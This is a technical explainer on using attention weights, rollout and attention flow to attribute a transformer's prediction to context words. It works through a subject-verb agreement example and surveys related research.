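# Using attention weights across layers to explain which context words drive a language model's predictions

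## Attention, layers and the question being asked

A language model assigns probabilities to the words that might fill a gap in a text, usually the gap at its end. Nearly all large language models are transformers, a neural-network design that Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for building them. Inside a transformer, the representation of each word takes in information from other words, in proportions set by numbers between 0 and 1 called attention weights. The weights are easy to draw as a heat map, so people often read them as showing which earlier words produced a prediction. That reading can be right or badly wrong, depending on how the weights enter the computation and what the person looking at the map wanted to know.

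### From text to prediction

Before a transformer processes text, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed list, usually of 32,000 to 128,000 entries. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which might become "un" and "happiness", while common words stay whole. Most tokenizers also mark the space before a word, so "are" as a separate word and "are" at the end of "square" are different entries. The model looks up a vector (a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers) for each token and from then on computes only with vectors.

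Left-to-right models, such as those in the GPT and Llama families, predict the next token from the tokens before it. BERT, an older model that researchers used for much of the early work on attention, was trained on masked-word prediction, which means it learned to predict hidden words in a text from the words on both sides.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the transformer along with the formula at its centre:

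Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each position in the text has a current vector, called its state. One attention computation, called a head, multiplies that state by three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value vector. Q, K and V stack these vectors for all positions, one per row, and d is the number of entries in a query or key. The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, which scores how well the two match. These scores tend to grow with d, and large scores would push the softmax into a range where its gradients are very small, so the head divides them by √d. The softmax then exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials in its row. This gives a row of positive numbers that sum to 1, called the attention weights. Multiplying by V gives each position a weighted sum of value vectors.

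Suppose that at the third word of "The keys to", the scaled scores for the three words are 1, 2 and 0. Their exponentials are 2.72, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the weights are 0.24 for "The", 0.67 for "keys" and 0.09 for "to". The head's output at "to" is 0.24 times the value vector of "The", plus 0.67 times that of "keys", plus 0.09 times its own. The attention weight only multiplies the value vector, which carries the content, so if the value vector of "keys" were close to zero, "keys" would add almost nothing to the output despite its weight of 0.67.

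Unlike BERT, a left-to-right model uses a causal mask to stop each position from drawing on later words. Without the mask, the model could copy the next word during training instead of predicting it. The mask sets the score of every later position to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes its weight exactly 0. For example, the position of "keys" can put weight only on "The" and on itself.

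Each layer runs several heads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices, then joins their outputs and passes the result through one more matrix. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately. BERT's base version stacks 12 layers of 12 heads, for 144 heads in total. According to Roitman's book, the smallest Llama 3.1 model has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024, and the largest has 16,128. Every head produces its own matrix of attention weights for the same sentence, so getting a single number for the attention on a word requires choosing how to combine them.

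The remaining part is the residual connection. Neither the heads nor the feed-forward network replace a position's state; the model adds what they compute to the state that was already there:

new state = old state + output of the heads (or of the feed-forward network)

Vaswani and colleagues normalised the vector after this addition, and current models normalise the input to the heads instead, but both designs carry the old state forward. Attention weights don't measure the part that the residual connection carries, so a head at "cabinet" may put all of its weight on "keys" while the state at "cabinet" still consists mostly of what it held before. After the last layer, the model turns a position's state into one score (a logit) for every token in the vocabulary, and a final softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

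### The keys to the cabinet

One example is a model's choice between "are" and "is" to continue the sentence "The keys to the cabinet probably ...". The correct verb is "are" because the subject, "keys", is plural, but the nearer noun, "cabinet", is singular and favors "is".

Sentences with this structure come from psycholinguistics. Bock and Miller found in 1991 that speakers who had to continue "the key to the cabinets" often said "are", an error known as agreement attraction. *A Language Model with Limited Memory Capacity Captures Interference* (2023) examines this error in language models. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive Dependencies* (2016) reports the same kind of error in LSTMs, an older type of network, with slightly more errors when the distracting noun was plural than when it was singular.

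The sentence is useful here because simple strategies give the wrong verb. Michaelov and Arnett (2025), in *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, tracked how small transformers handled such sentences during training. At first the models preferred "is" almost everywhere, which fits with it being the more frequent word. Then accuracy on plural subjects rose sharply, except where a singular noun stood between subject and verb, which suggests that the models had begun to match the verb to the nearest noun. Accuracy on these exceptions improved only later. A model at either of the early stages would continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". If a model prefers "are", it is hard to see where the preference could come from other than "keys", so we have an expected answer to check an explanation against.

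The adverb also matters because without "probably", the model would predict the verb from the position of "cabinet". The state there would already contain that noun's number through the residual connection, which attention weights don't show. "Probably" is neither singular nor plural, so any information about number in its state must have come from other positions through attention.

### Three different questions

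Someone who asks which word the model used may be asking which words a position attends to, what information reaches the final position, or what would change the prediction.

One row of a head's attention matrix shows which positions receive high attention weights from a given position. The row gives this exactly, but only for one head in one layer. *What Does BERT Look At?* (Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2019) describes the weight as governing how much a word counts when the model computes the next representation of the current word. From the second layer on, however, a head weights states that are already mixtures of several words.

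The information that reaches the final position therefore depends on everything that happened in the layers below. In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) used gradients on 1,800 examples to estimate how strongly each head's output depended on the states entering that head and on the original input words. Attention weights agreed closely with the dependence on the incoming states, with a correlation above 0.85 for 90% of heads. Their agreement with the dependence on the input words weakened in higher layers. After four layers the correlation was below 0.5 for most heads, and in the last four layers the median was below 0.25. A gradient is only a local approximation, and it may well be less accurate across ten layers than across one, so the exact figures are somewhat uncertain. Still, the drop is too large to justify treating a late layer's attention to the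 position of "cabinet" as attention to the word "cabinet".

Information from a word can also reach the position where the model makes its prediction without affecting that prediction. Whether the word matters depends on what the model would have predicted from a different input, so the direct way to find out is to change the input. *Learning from Context* (2026) includes a test that replaces only "key" with "keys" in "The key near the cabinets is still here" and checks whether the model's preferred verb switches to "are".

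The three questions could easily have different answers in the running example. Suppose an early layer copies the plural number of "keys" into the position of "cabinet". If a late head at "probably" then puts most of its weight on "cabinet", the information that reaches the final position concerns "keys", along with a good deal about cabinets. Replacing "keys" with "key" changes the predicted verb from plural to singular, while replacing "cabinet" with "drawer" probably changes very little.

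Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026), in *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, object to attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights through the layers, because it does not measure how much each input position contributes to the final prediction. Their own measure follows the effect of the input on the prediction through the states of each layer. In the last layer, it puts nearly all the importance on the position just before the predicted word. This result mostly reflects the architecture rather than the word at that position, since the model computes the prediction from that position's state, and earlier layers have already moved the useful information into it.

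### Choosing the quantity to explain

Several choices affect the result enough that an analyst should fix them before computing anything. The most consequential is the quantity to explain. The obvious candidate is the probability of "are". Its logarithm is often more convenient, because it treats a fall from 0.30 to 0.15 and a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 alike, as halvings. The third option is the log-odds of "are" over "is":

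log p(are) − log p(is) = z(are) − z(is)

Here z is the logit, the score before the final softmax. Both probabilities have the same denominator, a sum over the whole vocabulary, which cancels in the subtraction, so other words' logits don't affect the log-odds. The log-odds are positive when the model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", and negative when it gives "are" a lower one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the model gives "are" a probability of 0.30 and "is" 0.10. Deleting "probably" raises these to 0.45 and 0.15. The probability of "are" rises considerably, but the ratio is still three to one and the log-odds are still 1.10, so the adverb affected how likely a form of "to be" was at this point but not the choice between the forms. If "probably" is restored and "keys" is replaced with "key", the probabilities might become 0.08 and 0.32. The log-odds would then drop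 from 1.10 to −1.39, so this change does affect the choice between "are" and "is", which is what the question was about.

Yin and Neubig (2022) argue in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* that a model has to settle a word's part of speech, number, tense and meaning all at once, so an explanation of the prediction alone lumps together the evidence for all of these. For example, GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary scores usually give most of the credit to the token just before the prediction, here "from", which calls for a verb in "-ing". Contrastive scores highlight "dog" when explaining why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", and "stop" when explaining why it predicted "barking" instead of "walking".

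They also tested the idea on pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as subject-verb agreement, where a rule identifies the word that should determine the correct form. For GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, contrastive scores generally ranked that word higher than ordinary scores did, and ordinary scores did not always do better than random ones. The advantage tended to grow with the distance between that word and the prediction, which is encouraging for sentences where another noun comes between the subject and the verb. However, the test compares explanations with grammatical rules, and a model may arrive at the right verb in some other way. High agreement therefore makes an explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful, meaning true to what the model's prediction depends on.

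Attention weights alone cannot reflect any such contrast. The model computes them before it scores the vocabulary, so the attention row for "probably" is the same whether the question is why the model predicts "are" rather than "is" or "are" rather than "opened". Methods that use gradients or changes to the input can be applied to a specific contrast.

The two candidate words should preferably be single tokens. This is normally true of "are" and "is", but it may not be true of other verbs. In the models that Michaelov and Arnett studied, "admire" was one token and "admires" was two. They added up the log-probabilities of the pieces and analysed such verbs separately, which seems wise, since every extra piece can only lower the total. The entry to look up for "are" is the one with the space marker, which shows that it begins a new word.

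### Finding the right row

A matrix of attention weights has one row for each position that looks and one column for each position it may look at. In a left-to-right model the word at position t comes from the state at position t − 1. If every word of the example is one token, the positions line up like this:

| Position | Token | May attend to | Its last state predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The | position 1 | keys |
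| 2 | keys | positions 1–2 | to |
| 3 | to | positions 1–3 | the |
| 4 | the | positions 1–4 | cabinet |
| 5 | cabinet | positions 1–5 | probably |
| 6 | probably | positions 1–6 | are or is |

The model predicts "are" from the position of "probably", so the row for "probably" is the one to read. If the input is the complete sentence, the row for "are" will also look reasonable, but it belongs to the prediction of the word after "are". The safest approach is to stop the input just before the verb and compare the scores of the two verb forms, as *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs* (2020) does. In a masked-word model, the row to read is that of the mask token in the gap, and the context includes the words to the right of the gap.

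### Word pieces and special tokens

Models assign attention weights to tokens, so the weights for a split word have to be combined to give a score for the whole word. Clark and colleagues, who found that about 8% of words in their data were split, sum the weights on a word's pieces to get attention to the word, and average the rows of its pieces to get attention from it. Others have adopted this rule, including *Logion* (2023), which applies BERT to Greek philology. If a tokenizer cut "cabinet" into "cab" and "inet", and the row for "probably" had weights of 0.10 and 0.15 on them, the weight on "cabinet" would be 0.25. Summing columns doesn't change a row's total, and the average of rows that sum to 1 also sums to 1, so the combined weights can still be read as shares of attention.

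The rule needs some care in a left-to-right model. If the last word of the context is itself split, only its final piece produces the prediction, so it is better to read that piece's row alone than to average in rows that play no part. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) uses the vector of a word's first piece to represent the whole word, which works even less well in this setting. The choice is defensible with BERT, because the first piece can draw on the later ones. Under a causal mask it cannot, so the state at "cab" is the same whether the text goes on to "cabinet" or to "cable". Merging pieces in every layer and then combining the layers also gives a different result from combining the layers first and merging at the end, and only the second order keeps track of what information each piece passed on.

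Some tokens correspond to no word. BERT's input begins with a classification token and ends with a separator token, and many left-to-right models add a marker at the start of the text. These tokens can receive a large share of the attention. Clark and colleagues found that over half of BERT's attention in layers 6 to 10 went to the separator. It occurred twice in 128 tokens, so it would have received about 1/64 of the attention if the weights were spread evenly. In left-to-right models, the first token often receives much of the attention in a similar way and is called an attention sink. Removing the start marker doesn't reliably fix this, because "The" then comes first and may become the sink instead.

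It is better to keep special tokens in the computation and decide beforehand how to report them. The analyst can either list their share of attention separately or remove it and rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1. Rescaling preserves the ranking of the words but makes small differences look large. If the start marker has a weight of 0.90 and "keys" has 0.05, rescaling raises "keys" to 0.50. An analyst who rescales should also report the share removed.

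### What access the analysis needs

Reading attention weights requires the model's parameters and software that exposes its intermediate results. Even then, the weights may not be available, because fast code such as FlashAttention works through the attention matrix in small tiles and never stores it whole. It does this because a full matrix has one entry for every pair of tokens, and by Roitman's figures a single matrix for a context of 128,000 tokens would occupy 64 gigabytes.

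Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, part of the documentation for a widely used library for running open models, lists several of these implementations. All perform the same computation, and the default is a fast one called SDPA. The basic version, which does build the full matrix, is called "eager" and is selected by loading the model with `attn_implementation="eager"`. A 2024 change to the library, Hugging Face's *Add support for sdpa*, includes a note that SDPA cannot return attention weights and that requesting them triggers a warning and a switch to the slower eager code. It is safer to select the eager version explicitly than to rely on this switch, and to check that the weights are returned and that each row sums to 1. The loss of speed is negligible for a six-word sentence.

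Measuring how a change to the input affects the probabilities of "are" and "is" requires much less access to the model than examining its attention weights. Some closed models provide these probabilities but not their attention weights.

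## Combining attention across heads and layers

A model with 12 layers of 12 heads has 144 attention weights from "probably" to "keys", and an analyst who wants a single score for "keys" has to combine them. Simple procedures average the weights or take the largest. Others trace the weights back through the layers, so that attention to the position of "cabinet" counts partly as attention to "keys". Each procedure produces an attention map, with one score per context word, but different procedures can rank the words differently from the same weights.

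A small example makes the differences easy to check by hand. It keeps only "keys", "cabinet" and "probably" from the running sentence, and gives an imaginary model two layers with one head each. (With several heads, the rows below would be averages over the heads.) The weights are invented:

| Position that attends | Layer 1: weights on keys, cabinet, probably | Layer 2: weights on keys, cabinet, probably |
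|---|---|---|
| keys | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 |
| cabinet | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| probably | 0.2, 0.6, 0.2 | 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 |

W₁ and W₂ are the attention matrices for layers 1 and 2. In both, the relevant row is the one for "probably", which puts most of its weight on "cabinet". But in layer 1, "cabinet" puts a weight of 0.8 on "keys", so the state at "cabinet" that "probably" draws on in layer 2 may contain more information about "keys" than about "cabinet".

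### Last layer, mean and maximum

The quickest attention map is the last layer's row for the predicting position, averaged over the heads:

score of word i = (1/H) Σₕ W(L,h)[t, i]

Here H is the number of heads, L the last layer and t the predicting position. In the example, the method gives 0.10 for "keys", 0.70 for "cabinet" and 0.20 for "probably". *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* (2026) includes this method for a text classifier, where the relevant row is the classification token's. The method needs almost no computation beyond running the model, but it assumes that each position in the last layer still represents its original word, which is usually false because the states have mixed too much by then.

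Taking the mean brings in the other layers:

score of word i = (1/LH) Σₗ Σₕ W(l,h)[t, i]

The two rows for "probably" average to 0.15, 0.65 and 0.20. Each row sums to 1, so the mean does too. The analyst needs only one row from each head, or about a million numbers for a model with 32 layers of 32 heads and a context of 1,000 tokens.

Taking the mean assumes that all heads and layers matter equally, and that only direct attention from the predicting position matters. Because of the second assumption, the mean in the example would still be 0.15, 0.65 and 0.20 if "cabinet" put all of its layer 1 weight on itself and none on "keys", even though hardly any information about "keys" could then reach "probably".

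The maximum replaces the average with the largest weight that any head in any layer puts on the word:

score of word i = max over l and h of W(l,h)[t, i]

Taking the maximum gives 0.20, 0.70 and 0.20, which add up to 1.10, so the scores are no longer shares unless the analyst rescales them. The maximum can still be useful because heads may specialise. If one head out of 144 gave "keys" a weight of 0.9 and the rest gave it zero, the mean would be about 0.006 and the maximum 0.9. But a single head can then set a word's score even if that head's output has no influence on the prediction.

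*Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (Lan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) scores each word by taking its largest weight m over the heads of each layer, replacing m with 0.8m + 0.2, and multiplying the results over all layers. The added 0.2 prevents a single layer with no attention to a word from reducing its score to zero. In the example, "keys" gets 0.36 × 0.28 = 0.10, "cabinet" 0.68 × 0.76 = 0.52 and "probably" 0.36 × 0.36 = 0.13. A high score therefore means that the predicting position attended strongly to that word's position in most layers.

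They tested taking the maximum over heads on Llama 3.1-8B with 350 reading-comprehension questions, scoring each map by how well it ranked the words of the correct answer above the rest of the passage. The maximum scored 0.601, the mean 0.570 and the minimum 0.443. This somewhat supports the idea that heads are specialised, although the gap between maximum and mean is small. A map can also score well by highlighting the answer, whether or not the model relied on those words.

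All of these procedures use only the attention rows of the predicting position, so none of them can attribute to "keys" the information that moved from it to "cabinet". That attribution also requires the rows of the other positions.

### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout and attention flow for this purpose. Both begin with an adjustment for the residual connection. If V is the matrix of states entering a layer and the heads simply mix these states with weights W, then adding the old states back gives

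new V = V + WV = (W + I)V

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The rows of W + I sum to 2, so Abnar and Zuidema divide by 2 and get A = 0.5W + 0.5I. Rollout then takes four steps:

1. Average the heads in each layer to get one matrix W per layer.
2. Replace each W with A = 0.5W + 0.5I.
3. Multiply the matrices, with the last layer on the left: R = A_L ··· A₂A₁.
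4. Read the row of R for the predicting position.

In the example, the adjusted layer 1 rows are (1, 0, 0) for "keys", (0.4, 0.6, 0) for "cabinet" and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for "probably". The layer 2 row for "probably" becomes (0.05, 0.35, 0.6). Multiplying that row by the layer 1 matrix gives:

- keys: 0.05 × 1 + 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.25
- cabinet: 0.35 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.39
- probably: 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36

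Rollout corresponds to a random walk that starts at "probably" after the last layer and moves down towards the input. At each layer, the walk stays where it is with probability one half, and otherwise jumps to a position chosen according to the attention weights. A word's rollout score is the probability that the walk ends there. Walks through "cabinet" contribute more than half of the score for "keys" (0.14 out of 0.25), and the mean does not count them.

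The order of multiplication is easy to get wrong. *A Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Explainability in Media Bias Detection* prints the product with the first layer on the left, although it reads the scores from the row of the attending position. In the example, that order gives about 0.21, 0.44 and 0.36, which look as reasonable as the correct scores. A simple check is to compute a two-layer case by hand and compare it with the code's output.

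Abnar and Zuidema say that rollout takes on the order of d·n² operations, for d layers and n tokens. This holds if the analyst needs only one row and multiplies it through the layers from the top down, as above. Multiplying the full matrices takes on the order of n³ operations per layer. Memory can be a bigger obstacle, since rollout needs every row of every layer's matrix. When Lan and colleagues summarised news articles of up to 3,936 tokens with Llama 3.1-8B, rollout used 42.6 gigabytes of memory on average, compared with 16.1 for running the model alone and 18.0 for their own method. The rollout average excludes articles on which it ran out of memory.

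Rollout averages the heads in each layer before multiplying the layers together. The product of two averages is the average over all pairs of heads, so rollout treats every head in layer 2 as drawing equally on the output of every head in layer 1. With six layers of eight heads, it averages over 262,144 chains of heads, of which the model may use only a few. Abnar and Zuidema note that an analyst can also treat heads separately, but would then have to account for how information mixes between them.

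The main assumption is that information moves through the network linearly, in proportion to the attention weights. The learned matrices in each head and the feed-forward network in each layer both break this assumption. Zhang and von Delft (2025), in *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence (AI) Analysis of Strongly Correlated Electrons*, built a network that fits it better. Their model classifies simulated arrangements of electrons on a grid. It has two attention layers with one head each, no normalisation between the layers, and all feed-forward processing at the end. These simplifications, which a language model lacks, allowed them to interpret the attention layers as a random process, and on their data the model did almost as well as a more standard design.

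### How much depends on the residual term

Without the residual term, the last row of W₂W₁ in the example is 0.70 for "keys", 0.26 for "cabinet" and 0.04 for "probably". Rollout uses the same attention weights but ranks "cabinet" first and "keys" last. The only difference between the two calculations is rollout's assumption that half of each state comes from the residual connection.

Nothing in the model sets this share at one half. The figure comes from rescaling the rows of W + I, and would be right only if the heads' output and the old state contributed equally at every position in every layer. To see how sensitive the result is, replace the formula with A = (1 − r)W + rI, where r is the share that the residual connection carries. Multiplying out the two layers gives

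A₂A₁ = (1 − r)²W₂W₁ + r(1 − r)(W₁ + W₂) + r²I

and the scores for the last position are:

| Residual share r | keys | cabinet | probably | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 | keys |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.13 | keys |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | cabinet |
| 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.46 | probably |

"Keys" ranks first when r is below about 0.31, "cabinet" when r is between about 0.31 and 0.52, and "probably" when r is above about 0.52. The standard value of 0.5 is therefore very close to a point where the top word changes. This example is invented, and the ranking may be much more stable with other weights. Rerunning rollout with two or three values of r takes almost no time, and a word that stays first across them is a much safer finding than one that leads only at 0.5.

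Dropping the residual term by setting r to 0 assumes that each position carries its own word from one layer to the next only by attending to itself. This is false for any transformer with residual connections, so the resulting agreement with the grammar is a poor reason to drop the term. It is better to estimate the residual share from the vectors that the model adds together.

The effect of the residual term also depends on depth. With r at 0.5, rollout over L layers averages over all 2ᴸ ways of choosing either the attention matrix or the identity at each layer. In the two-layer example, the path that takes the identity at both layers contributes 0.25 of the 0.36 that "probably" receives. The weight of the all-identity path falls to 1/64 in a six-layer model and to less than one part in a billion in a 32-layer model. A typical path in the 32-layer model includes about 16 attention steps.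 Under a causal mask, each of those steps can only lead to the same word or an earlier one, so rollout favours words near the start of the text.

### Attention flow

Attention flow uses the same adjusted matrices but treats each weight as a capacity, like the width of a pipe, instead of a proportion. The network has one node for every position at the input and after each layer, and an edge for every attention weight. For each context word, the analyst computes the largest possible flow from the predicting position in the top layer to that word at the input. The flow on an edge cannot exceed its capacity, and whatever enters an intermediate node must leave it.

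A single path can carry no more than its narrowest edge. For "keys" in the example there are three paths from "probably":

- through "keys" after layer 1: the smaller of 0.05 and 1, which is 0.05
- through "cabinet": the smaller of 0.35 and 0.4, which is 0.35
- through "probably": the smaller of 0.6 and 0.1, which is 0.10

They add up to 0.50. The same calculation gives 0.35 + 0.30 = 0.65 for "cabinet" and 0.60 for "probably". Adding the paths works here because no two paths to the same word share an edge in a two-layer network. In deeper networks, paths share edges, and adding them would send more through an edge than it can hold, so the analyst needs a maximum-flow algorithm. Standard graph software, such as the Python library NetworkX, includes one.

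The scores add up to 1.75 because each one is calculated separately, with the full capacity of the network available, so they are not shares of a total. Flow assumes the most favorable routing for each word, which makes its score an upper limit on what the attention weights would allow. A word's flow score is therefore never below its rollout score.

Set side by side, the procedures give the following results for the same two matrices:

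| Procedure | keys | cabinet | probably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Mean | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| Maximum | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| Product without residual term | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.04 |
| Rollout | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 |
| Flow | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

"Cabinet" comes first in all but one row. This agreement is weak evidence because the last-layer map, the mean and the maximum all use the same direct weights, and rollout and flow make the same assumption about residual connections.

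Flow also takes far more computation than rollout. For d layers and n tokens, Abnar and Zuidema put rollout on the order of d·n² operations and flow on the order of d²·n⁴. With 32 layers and 1,000 tokens, that is 32 million for rollout and about 10¹⁵ for flow. These are worst-case figures, and flow is manageable for short texts. In *Attention Flows for General Transformers*, Metzger, Siber and colleagues (2022) took 1.4 to 2.1 seconds on a personal computer to compute flow in GPT-2 for a seven-word prompt and the first few words of its continuation. For longer texts, they suggest skipping or merging layers, or grouping tokens into a single node, which loses some detail.

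### The experiments behind rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a task very close to the running example. They trained a transformer to read a sentence up to its verb and decide whether the verb should be singular or plural. The model had 6 layers of 8 heads, states of 128 numbers and no causal mask, and it made its decision from a classification token. It was right 96% of the time.

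To find out which words mattered, they replaced each word in turn with an "unknown" token and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. They called this blank-out. For 2,000 test sentences they then computed the rank correlation between the blank-out scores and the attention from the classification token. A rank correlation is 1 when two lists put the words in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. The averages, layer by layer, were:

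| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, rollout and flow are clearly better than raw attention. People usually cite the paper for this result, which supports the idea that late attention weights are more informative about the input once they have been traced back to it. Results varied a lot between sentences, with a standard deviation in the last layer of 0.39 for raw attention and a little over 0.2 for the other two methods.

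Raw attention in layer 1 (the first row) reached 0.69, nearly the same as the best result for rollout or flow, with no further calculation. The positions in the first layer still hold the original words, so there is nothing to trace back. For this model, an analyst could have done almost as well by reading only the first layer. This may not hold for larger models, but a study of attention maps ought to include the first layer as a simple baseline.

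The drop from 0.69 to 0.32 in layer 1 is also curious, because the residual term is the only difference between raw attention and the other methods in that layer. Halving all the weights does not change their order, and the term can only move the classification token's own entry up the list, so that entry probably causes the whole drop. It would be sensible to leave the predicting position out of such comparisons, or at least to report the results with and without it.

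Abnar and Zuidema found that flow correlated slightly better than rollout with input gradients, which estimate how much the output would respond to a small change in each input vector. In the last layer, the correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. They suggest that rollout's strictness does not help when so many of its assumptions are only approximate, and that flow's looser treatment of the weights does less harm. However, flow spreads its scores over a group of words without distinguishing sharply between them.

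In one example, "the article on NNP large systems", where NNP stands for a proper noun, the model correctly chose a singular verb, and changing "article" to "articles" reversed its choice. But rollout and flow both gave high scores to "systems" as well as "article", so a reader who had only these scores could not tell which noun determined the verb.

Abnar and Zuidema found much lower correlations for DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to tell positive from negative film reviews. On 100 sentences, the last-layer correlations with input gradients were 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. The methods rank in the same order as before, but the standard deviation between sentences was about 0.2, so differences this small could easily be noise. There are no blank-out results for DistilBERT, so these figures should be compared with the verb model's gradient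 correlations, which were 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow.

The verb model was a favourable case because it learned only one decision with two possible answers, so its heads had little to do beyond finding the subject and passing on its number. The correct answer normally depends on a single noun, whereas the sentiment of a review may depend on several words and how they combine. DistilBERT had also learned to model general text before it was trained on reviews, so many of its heads may serve purposes that have little to do with sentiment. Both models have six layers, so depth can't explain the difference. A large language model is more like DistilBERT than the verb model in these respects. It also has a causal mask, and Abnar and Zuidema warn that this requires a correction before either method is applied.

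### Does flow produce Shapley values?

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021), in *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*, argued that flow has a stronger theoretical justification than other attention maps. The Shapley value comes from game theory and is a way to divide a joint payoff among players who contributed unequally. It requires a payoff function v, which specifies how much each subset of the players would earn without the others. A player's Shapley value is the average amount by which the payoff rises when that player joins, taken over all n! orders in which the n players could join:

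φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ over orders [v(players before i, plus i) − v(players before i)]

The Shapley value is the only way to divide a game's payoff among its players that distributes the whole payoff, gives nothing to a player who never changes the payoff, gives equal shares to players with identical effects, and makes each player's share in two combined games the sum of their shares in the separate games. If an attention map had these properties with respect to the model's prediction, that would be a strong reason to use it.

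Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treat the positions in one layer, such as the input words, as players in a game where a subset's payoff is the total attention flow through its positions. They reason that positions in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one does not change the flow through the others. Each word then adds the same amount no matter which words joined before it, and that amount is its Shapley value.

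Metzger and colleagues pointed out that this step fails because words can compete for the same capacity elsewhere in the network. In the worked example, the node for "cabinet" after layer 1 can receive at most 0.35 from "probably", and it can pass this on to "keys" or to "cabinet" but not in full to both. The maximum flow is 0.50 to "keys" alone and 0.65 to "cabinet" alone, but 0.80 to the two together, which is less than their sum of 1.15. If the payoff of each subset is the maximum flow to it, the formula above gives Shapley values of 0.275 for "keys", 0.325 for "cabinet" and 0.40 for "probably". The flow scores were 0.50, 0.65 and 0.60, so they rank "cabinet" first, while the Shapley values rank "probably" first.

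Computing one maximum flow to all the words together and holding it fixed can avoid this problem. But *Generalized Attention Flow* (Azarkhalili and Libbrecht, 2025) showed that this flow isn't unique. In the example, the total is 1.00, and a maximum flow may divide it among "keys", "cabinet" and "probably" as 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20; as 0.05, 0.65 and 0.30; or as 0.05, 0.35 and 0.60. Each division ranks a different word first. When Azarkhalili and Libbrecht built the same network in two equivalent ways, the two versions gave different scores for every sentence they tried. They add a penalty that grows as the flow on any edge approaches zero or its capacity, which leaves exactly one best flow.

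Metzger and colleagues compute a separate maximum flow for each word, as in the worked example, and define the payoff of a subset as the sum of its words' flows. The scores are Shapley values under that definition, but Metzger and colleagues call this result trivial. It holds for any list of numbers. For example, if the payoff of a set of words were its total number of letters, the Shapley value of "keys" would be 4 and that of "cabinet" would be 7. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also prove that raw attention and rollout can never be Shapley values, but their proofs assume that the attention on a removed word passes to the remaining words. If the scores stay fixed, as they do for flow, raw attention and rollout are Shapley values in the same trivial way.

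More importantly for an analyst, the payoff in every version of the argument is an amount of flow calculated from attention weights, without using the model's prediction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky acknowledge that the payoff does not reflect whether a prediction is correct, though they describe it as reflecting the model's confidence. Even that description seems too generous when the flow starts from a single predicting position. The total is then always exactly 1, whether the model is certain of "are" or undecided between "are" and "is", because every row of weights sums to 1 and dividing the flow in the same proportions as rollout never exceeds a capacity.

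The guarantees of Shapley values therefore don't carry over to the model's prediction. A word with a value vector close to zero could have a high flow score and no effect on the verb. To get Shapley values for the prediction itself, the payoff would have to be something like the log-odds of "are" over "is" when the model receives only the words in the subset. That takes one run for each subset, or 64 for the six words of the full sentence and over a million for 20 words. It also requires choosing what to put in place of the missing words. Attention flow avoids these runs only because it measures something other than each word's effect on the prediction.

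### What people use on left-to-right models

Recent work on left-to-right models mostly uses the mean, often as a baseline. In *Tokengeist*, Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) test five methods for tracing a statement to earlier turns of a conversation, including the plain mean over all layers and heads, on models such as Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They add up or compare scores by sentence instead of by token, because attention often spikes on punctuation and common words. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) uses the same mean for a model that processes images and text, and sums the scores over the tokens in each image region.

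Tang and colleagues also encountered indirect attention on a larger scale, across the turns of a conversation. In one example, an airline's support agent says that the customer's insurance will cover a full refund. A single attribution step selects the message confirming the cancellation, which doesn't mention insurance, and misses both the customer's stated health reason and the customer number that led to the insurance record. The agent had already combined these sources in an earlier turn. Tang and colleagues therefore repeat the attribution step from each selected turn, working backwards. Across their four models, this raised the share of original sources found from 11–38% to 82–94%. The method follows the same reasoning as rollout but traces attention from turn to turn instead of layer to layer.

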